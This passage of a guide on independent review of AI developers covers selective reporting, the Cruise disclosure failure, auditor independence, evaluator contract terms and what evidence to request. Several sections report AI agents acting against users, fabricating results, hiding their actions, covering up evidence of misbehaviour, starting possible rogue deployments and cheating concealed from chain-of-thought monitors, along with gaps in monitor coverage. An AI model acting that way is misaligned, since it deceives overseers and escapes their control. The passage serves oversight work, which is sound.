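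Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials were. Reporting was better than for the older drugs, even after the researchers adjusted for the trials' outcomes, but the other 8 negative trials were either unpublished or published with conclusions that disagreed with the FDA's.

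### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores, and developers advertise a high rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that the site let a small group of preferred developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

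In the paper's simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers also entered several variants on the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage this way even when the underlying models were identical.

The site's operators disputed much of this. They said they had published their policy on private testing in 2024, and that a developer is not treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. They also objected that the simulation treated all the variants as equally good, when the highest scorer among several different models may really be the best. Like the operators, several of the study's authors had a stake in the dispute, because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

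Real differences in quality between variants explain only part of the gain from choosing the best scorer. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the variation in variants' scores comes from real differences in quality and 40% from luck. If the best variant scores 50 points above the average, about 30 of those points are real and the other 20 should disappear on a retest. The retest should use only votes that users cast after the developer chose the variant.

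A retest has to use the model the public will get. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental, conversational version of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats the study's findings, including that the site showed closed models to users more often than open ones. It argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well the model performs in sustained work with serious consequences. If that is right, a developer that cites its rank as evidence of reliability misleads the reviewer by its choice of measure, even if the site counts votes fairly.

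### What Cruise did not tell its regulators

The Cruise case involved no statistics. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet because, Cruise later explained, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

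Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators. According to their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, more than 100 employees had received the information about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. At the briefings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, let the "video speak for itself", and wait for questions.

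| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video, with interruptions, and a full copy later that day | Nothing in the meeting or in the first two written reports |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
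| California Public Utilities Commission | No video until October 19 | Nothing in the first call or in the written reply of October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without interruptions | Confirmed it when they asked |
| Reporters | A shorter video that ended before the dragging | Nothing |

Staff knew the omission mattered. In notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting, they called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and they prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. At least two participants recalled that during the meeting the presenter once paused the video just after the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

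NHTSA's rules required a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. A deputy general counsel who did know was among those responsible for approving his draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging to it. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates.

The city officials learned the full story because their video worked and one of them asked whether the car had moved again. Cruise staff replayed the footage as many as half a dozen times and confirmed what it showed. But a reviewer can't count on noticing what a video shows. Several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had looked away from the screen in shock.

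Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop for a moment, but anyone who heard only that statement would conclude that it stayed there. According to the report, as relayed by Fortune (2024), the video was incomplete because the company was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. Cruise was right that the human driver had hit her first, and concentrating on that fact probably made it easier to leave out that its own car had moved again.

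The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 of its driving systems. Its chief executive and its chief product officer resigned in November, and a month later the company announced that it would lay off 900 people, about a quarter of its workforce, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

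Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The official outcomes were harsher. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The law firm's report is most credible where it embarrasses the clients who paid for it, and its finding on intent deserves less weight because the lawyers interviewed only one side.

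A reviewer who receives a recording or log should also get a written account of everything in it that bears on safety, from someone who has examined all of it. If Cruise's regulators had insisted on this on October 3, the bad internet connection would not have mattered.

### What to ask for

A reviewer should always ask how many times the developer ran the test, including abandoned runs and runs on variants it never released. If the question is "How many runs is this based on?", the developer can count only the runs it kept. It is safer to ask for every run since a given date and compare the answer with the computing records.

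The reviewer should also ask for registered test plans, which are dated documents that the developer hands over before testing starts. Each plan fixes the test, the model version, the number of runs, the stopping point and the main measure. The developer can still make sensible changes as long as it records them. A plan helps only if somebody compares it with the final report. A developer can rehearse a test in private and register the plan once it knows how the test will go, so the plan should list any earlier attempts.

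A reviewer should ask separately for discarded results, because a developer may have good reasons for throwing some out. Suppose the developer kept 200 runs, of which 20 failed, and discarded 30 because of technical faults, of which 24 had failed. The reported failure rate is 10%, but with the discarded runs included it is 19%. A faulty server should spoil passing and failing runs about equally, unless the agent's failures crashed it. The reviewer should read some of the discarded runs to find out why so many failed.

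Selective evidence can make an open developer look worse than a secretive one. If two developers have the same system, one that reports all ten runs might show an average of about 80%, while one that reports only its best run shows about 88%. A reviewer who ranks them on those figures gives both a reason to send less next time. The reviewer should compare averages with averages, and if a developer won't disclose how many runs it did, the reviewer should treat its figure as the best of many.

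## Agreeing the terms of the review

A reviewer can compare a developer's run counts with its computing records only if the developer has agreed to hand over both. The reviewer should get that agreement before starting work, while walking away is still easy. A month later, the developer will know that leaving is harder for the reviewer, who will have turned down other projects and told funders about this one.

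The two sides have to settle who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the review covers, how long it lasts, which staff the reviewer may talk to, what stays confidential, who approves publication, and what happens if the developer pulls out. The best evidence is about selection and payment, and it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat made many polluting factories hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

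Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- Each factory got an auditor at random and could not pick another.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to pay for proper measurements.
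- Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, returning to a random sample of factories to take the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them.

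Average emissions also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk now that the regulator knew their real readings. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the main results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved on its own.

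### What carries over to AI

Central payment should carry over fairly well, because a fund can collect money from four developers as easily as from 400 factories. Random assignment is harder if, for example, only three organisations can do a particular review. A lottery would still remove the reward for leniency, since a developer could not choose to rehire a lenient reviewer. But the same people would meet every few years and might become friends. And if each developer could object to one reviewer, the lottery would have only two left to pick from.

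Developers' worries about leaks could further shrink the pool of reviewers. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in autumn 2026 would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. With three qualified reviewers and four developers, that rule would leave one developer without a reviewer.

A second team can back-check some findings by rerunning a test or recounting the incidents in a log, much as Gujarat's technical staff could repeat a reading. It can't use this method to check a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, because two careful reviewers might disagree without either having made a mistake.

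The regulator is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to reproduce. Factories there faced a legal limit and penalties for exceeding it, whereas most findings about an AI system's behaviour trigger no penalty. Even an honest review might therefore change less than the Gujarat audits did. Publication has to provide some of the pressure that the regulator provided in Gujarat, which is one reason it matters so much who controls publication.

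### How reviewers drift towards a client

Many of the Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their readings were false, but reviewers can also lean towards a client without realising it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some of them played the auditor for the buyer or the seller. The researchers then asked for a private estimate of the company's true value and offered a reward for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors.

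Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) argue in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* that people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased assessments, because their private judgements shift along with their public ones. If so, threatening reviewers with punishment for lying will do little to reduce the bias, since they don't think they are lying.

The 2002 article also describes a study that found this bias in professionals. When 139 working auditors judged some ambiguous accounts, they were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company itself had hired them, even though there was no real client and no money changed hands. The bias could be stronger in a real engagement, which lasts longer and involves real people, but a real reviewer also has a reputation to protect, which could weaken it.

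Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weaker remedy than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised failed to discount the advice enough. A reviewer should still disclose its conflicts, but should also have someone who has never worked with the developer check its conclusions.

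### METR's pilot with four developers

METR tested its own terms in a pilot that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

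METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response. These terms were an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

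However, METR made two large concessions. Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without any note.

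METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed shows that they are wrong. But the lack of comparisons is not evidence that the four companies were equally safe.

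According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research described a similar pressure in their later investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redactions.

### Who pays

Fees can't explain METR's caution, because METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it depends on the companies for access and, probably to a lesser degree, for free computing credit.

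Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

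Accenture would have some advantages as a reviewer. It knows how businesses use AI, and because of its size it could survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could. But a harsh verdict on Claude could hurt its other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 that includes a joint business group.

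Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, illustrate this problem with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, for instance 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company at 2025 spending levels, comparable to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

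Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that both selects and pays the assessors. The fund must select them because, if developers still chose their own, an assessor that wanted more work would have to please the developer. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start the fund, so the fund's rules would need to keep the Forum out of individual appointments.

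A reviewer funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's money, but donations are unpredictable and may not cover regular reviews of every large developer. Government funding could be steadier, though a government that wants its national companies to win may not welcome bad news about them either. Of these options, a pooled fund that also assigns reviewers is closest to what worked in Gujarat. No such fund exists for frontier AI, so for now a donor-funded reviewer is usually preferable to one the developer pays.

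### Rules on independence

A reviewer can have a stake in the verdict even if the developer pays it nothing. Its staff may own shares in the developer, or hope to work for it or sell it something else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A small organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would fail this standard.

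In September 2026 a group of evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter's main demands are independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation. The letter also argues that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

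Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They want standard terms of engagement too, so that a developer cannot shop around for the auditor that asks for least. Standard terms would help reviewers as much as the public. A reviewer that insists on the right to publish currently risks losing the work to one that doesn't, but it would not face that risk if every competitor had to insist on the same right.

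AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio used, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Because these conditions are published, a reviewer can report any shortfall against them, such as the short time OpenAI gave SecureBio.

Rules about money and jobs do not cover friendships between assessors and a developer's staff. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for listed companies' auditors. The downside in AI is that a new team may need months to learn a developer's systems, and there may be no other qualified team. A reviewing organisation with several suitable people could rotate the lead assessor and keep some of the others.

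### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One Reuters source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

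Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

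The companies' worry was legitimate, because evaluators who work inside a developer will learn things that its rivals would pay for, and some may later work for those rivals. But a developer that can redact a report can sometimes use that power to control its conclusions. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could be barred from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the reviewer learned on site, the reviewer can publish almost nothing without permission, even though the developer has never asked to approve a conclusion.

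The agreement should list what the developer may redact, such as customer data or the details of a security weakness, and say that embarrassment is not a valid reason. The reviewer should see the text before anyone redacts it. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted report and assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This gave readers an outside opinion on redactions they couldn't check themselves.

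On October 15 Anthropic announced much better terms for METR than Reuters had described earlier that week. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

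Only some evaluators get these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first have a narrow scope and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio is in the first tier and METR is in the third. Trying out a new evaluator on a small job makes some sense, but promotion could become a reward for favourable reports, so Anthropic should publish what an evaluator must do to move up.

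On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its agreement, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, by contrast, is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models.

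| Engagement | Developer's control over publication | Other important limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | No approval of the public report, but redaction of non-public information | Silent exit |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Approval needed | Narrow scope |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
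| OpenAI and Apollo | Redaction of confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Pre-approved staff; rules on using what staff tell Apollo |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No public results about internal-only models | Six weeks |

A developer can also control a review by delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but other findings don't need the delay. If the developer decides when a fix is complete, it can postpone publication indefinitely. Researchers who find security flaws in software commonly give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing, and a review agreement could set a similar limit.

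Confidentiality should protect the reviewer too. A developer that has seen the test questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. The agreement should also stop the developer from reading the reviewer's drafts and internal messages. This may be difficult when the reviewer works on the developer's laptops.

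### Scope, time and access to staff

A narrow scope lets a small team do a thorough job, but it also lets a developer steer the reviewer away from the developer's weakest point. Each of OpenAI's four assessors has a specific task. METR, for example, is to examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

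Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work may well make the models safer, but it looks more like contract research than review, and OpenAI shouldn't count it as an outside check.

The agreement should let the reviewer follow a problem outside the original scope, or at least report that it asked to and the developer refused. Suppose a reviewer has agreed to examine one training run and finds signs that the same fault began in an earlier one. If the reviewer can't examine or mention the earlier run, the developer can keep earlier faults out of the report by choosing where the review starts.

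Apollo's six-person team will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. More time lets a reviewer test its first impressions, but it also gives the reviewer's staff time to become friends with the developer's. The review period should start when the reviewer's access works. Otherwise, a developer that takes three weeks to set up accounts uses up half of a six-week review. A review meant to inform a release should finish early enough for someone to delay the release.

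Access to staff has caused the sharpest complaints. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

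OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The developer would still know who talked. Three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI said they feared it was retreating from Altman's promise. A developer can reasonably ask that someone arrange interviews so they don't disrupt work, but it has no good reason to choose everyone who is interviewed.

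Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would learn more if Apollo could also describe the subject of the statement in general terms, because they can't judge how important a refusal is without knowing what it concerns.

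### If the developer withdraws

METR let developers withdraw without public notice, which probably helped it recruit four large developers for an untested process. No developer wanted to be the only one with a bad report, and each knew it could leave. But readers cannot tell whether a company missing from the report withdrew, refused or was never invited. A company that withdrew can therefore pass for one that had nothing to report, just as a developer can withhold a test result when readers don't know whether it ran the test.

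A small rate of withdrawal can make an industry look much safer. Suppose 20% of reviews would find something serious, and half of the developers facing such a finding withdraw. All the others stay. Out of every 100 reviews, 10 with serious findings and 80 without would reach publication, so only about 11% of the published reviews would contain serious findings. (These numbers are invented.)

It is better to announce the review when it begins and let either side leave, with a public notice if one does. The notice need only give the date, who ended the work and which parts were unfinished. If the developer has an innocent reason for leaving, such as a cancelled model, it can publish that too. The reviewer should return confidential material but keep the right to publish findings it has already reached, under the same redaction rules. Otherwise a developer could wait for the draft and withdraw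 if it disliked the conclusion.

The agreement should also name someone to settle disputes while the review continues. OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution. An outside arbitrator whom both sides accept in advance would be better than one of the developer's executives, and should be able to decide a disputed redaction within days. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

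### When to decline

A reviewer should decline a review if the developer can change or block the conclusions and the reviewer can't disclose that power. It should also decline if its fee or next contract depends on the result, if it or the people doing the work own shares in the developer, or if it isn't allowed to describe the limits of its scope and access. Readers would trust such a review more than it deserved and would have no way to find out.

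Publicly disclosed approval rights are harder to judge. SecureBio accepted a tier in which Anthropic must approve publication, and Anthropic has said so openly. Readers can allow for that, so such terms are defensible for a first, narrow engagement, but they would be harder to defend in the third or fourth year. The same applies to silent exit, because METR had reasons to offer it in a pilot that it would not have in a routine annual review.

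Some time limits are also too short to accept. If a developer offers five days for a question that needs 20, the reviewer can offer to answer a narrower question in that time and name it in the report's title. The reviewer should decline the review if the developer insists that the title name the original question.

The main argument against declining bad terms is that the developer may hire someone less careful, and the public will then know even less. That is sometimes true, and private work under bad terms can still fix real faults. A reviewer can take such work as a consultant, paid or unpaid, if the contract forbids the developer from calling it an independent review and lets the reviewer correct the developer publicly if it does. A developer that refuses these conditions probably wanted to use the reviewer's name more than it wanted the advice.

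## What information to ask developers for

A good agreement gives the reviewer the right to ask questions, but the developer might answer only what the reviewer asks. If the reviewer asks for "anything relevant to safety", the developer decides what is relevant. Specific written requests are harder to answer selectively, and any refusal is on record.

Reviewers can work faster by asking first for the developer's claims, then for the evidence behind them, and then who inside the company disagreed. A reviewer who starts by asking for all the logs can spend a month reading them before learning which claims they were supposed to support. The sample answers below are invented.

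### The claims and what would overturn them

The reviewer should ask for each safety claim as an exact sentence, with the model version, conditions and dates it covers. Developers don't usually write claims this way. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't generally make structured claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

The developer should also mark the claims that would change its conclusion if they were false. Otherwise, a reviewer can waste a week on evidence that the conclusion doesn't need. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticises Anthropic for offering several kinds of evidence for its main claims without making clear which mattered most.

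A good answer might be, "Our monitor reads every action by internal agents that can edit training code, and catches at least 90% of planted sabotage. If the true detection rate were below 70%, we would no longer call the risk low." An evasive answer would be that the company practises defence in depth, so no single safeguard is critical. This may be true, but a developer that believes it should be able to say how many safeguards could fail at once before the risk became unacceptable.

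For each claim that the developer's conclusion depends on, the reviewer should then ask what test result would have changed that conclusion. If no result would have, the test wasn't evidence for the conclusion, however well the model did. The best answer is a stopping rule that the developer wrote and dated before the test.

When asked what results would have changed its conclusion, a developer may reply, "We considered the totality of the evidence." This can be honest, since judgements about risk combine many sources, but it is also a common way to avoid the question. The reviewer can then pick one result and ask what the developer would have concluded if it had come out the other way. A developer that never set a threshold should admit this and set one for the next test. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, partly because this would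 reveal surprises.

### Test runs, incidents and near misses

The reviewer needs a list of every run of each test the developer cites, including abandoned runs, because the developer could report only the best of ten runs, which looks better than the average. A good list comes directly from the system that launches the jobs and gives each run's date, model version and result, plus the reason if it was stopped early. It will probably include crashed jobs and a few runs that nobody can explain, so a list without any is a reason to ask more. An evasive developer sends "all valid runs" without explaining who decided which runs were valid.

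The reviewer should ask at the same time for whatever it needs to repeat the most important tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this may include a nearly identical model version and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to provide. Such detail matters because minor differences in wording can change a model's score.

Incident logs record what happened outside the tests. They should include near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a database but lacked permission. Risk reports often argue that a model is safe because nobody has seen it do anything alarming, but this is persuasive only if somebody was looking for such behavior. The Forum lists a similar mistake, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, as a common flaw in safety reasoning. METR told Anthropic that such arguments would be more convincing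 if the company put more effort into documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

An empty incident log should worry a reviewer more than a long one, because a developer that reports no incidents probably defines them narrowly or detects them poorly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's 2026 pilot with four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

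A good answer includes the log, an estimate of how much agent activity anyone checked, and an explanation of how the company discovered each incident and how long that took. For example, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. An evasive answer is that no incidents met the company's reporting threshold. The reviewer should then ask what the threshold is and request every incident below it.

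The reviewer should also ask who can edit the logs, and whether any agents can. In October 2026 METR published a warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In a summary of the warning in its *Updates*, METR recommends treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

### Training history and safeguards

A reviewer needs to know how the developer trained the system because training can remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would report an improvement either way.

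Reviewers should ask the developer to list each stage of training, what it rewarded, and whether any reward could have depended on the chain of thought, even indirectly. "We did not deliberately train the chain of thought" is an evasive answer because it leaves out accidental training. Reviewers should ask who checked for that and how.

The training history should include changes made after the tests and the dates when staff began using each version, since internal use can start well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

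For each safeguard, the reviewer should ask how often it fails and how the developer measured this. Design documents are not enough because they only describe how the safeguard should work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this limit of document-based reviews.

The measurements should cover every step from misbehaviour to response. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor covers 80% of agents' activity and catches 90% of the sabotage it sees, and that staff read half of its alerts within a day. If these rates are independent, someone learns of an act of sabotage within a day only 36% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). A developer that reports only the 90% is accurate but leaves out the two larger weaknesses, which are the activity the monitor doesn't cover and the alerts that staff don't read in time. A developer that is asked about internal agents and replies that "the monitor runs on all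 customer traffic" is evading the question.

The failure rates a developer measures are also likely to be too low, since its tests include only the attacks its staff thought of. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that autumn and also found some. The reviewer should ask who tried to defeat each safeguard, how long they had, and whether they had helped build it.

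### Internal criticism and overruled advice

Earlier drafts of a risk report show which caveats its authors removed. Suppose a draft said that the monitor "has not been tested on subtle sabotage" and the final version said that it "performs well across our test suite". Both statements may be accurate, but the reviewer would want to know who made the change and why. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as a new test run between the two drafts.

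Some developers already have staff whose job is to criticise the argument. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's 2025 risk report, for example, and Anthropic gave METR a draft of that review. A good answer to this request includes the criticisms in the critics' own words and the response to each. A summary by the people who wrote the argument is a poor substitute. A statement such as "The final report reflects all internal feedback" is almost useless to the reviewer, because it could mean that the developer considered some criticisms and rejected them.

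Staff who expect outsiders to read their comments on drafts may write fewer of them, or make them in conversation instead. The reviewer can reduce this risk by reading drafts on site and agreeing not to quote or name individual staff. The developer may also withhold legally privileged documents, in which case the reviewer should at least ask how many there are and what subjects they cover.

Finally, the reviewer should ask about decisions that managers made against the advice of safety or security staff. These show what happens when safety conflicts with a deadline, which a written policy can't. The request might cover every time in the past year that managers rejected a recommendation to delay, restrict or further test a system. A good answer includes who made each decision, why, and what happened afterwards. Managers are sometimes right to reject advice, so a list of several overruled recommendations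 may be reassuring if the reasons are sound.

The statement "All releases followed our governance process" is evasive, since the process may allow a manager to overrule anyone. A developer's report that it has never overruled its safety staff could also be true only because the staff have learned not to object. The reviewer can't tell from the documents whether this has happened and will have to speak to staff.

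### What each level of access allows

How much a reviewer can rely on a developer's answers depends on what else the reviewer can see. With public documents alone, a reviewer can check whether the developer's argument is consistent, but not whether the evidence is complete. Raw records can show whether a test took place as described. With access to the model, the reviewer can repeat the test, but can't tell how many times the developer had already run it. Staff can explain where practice differs from the documents, though they may misremember or know only their own part of the work.

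The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Typical access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions, chains of thought, written statements, some non-public information, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
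| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
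| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

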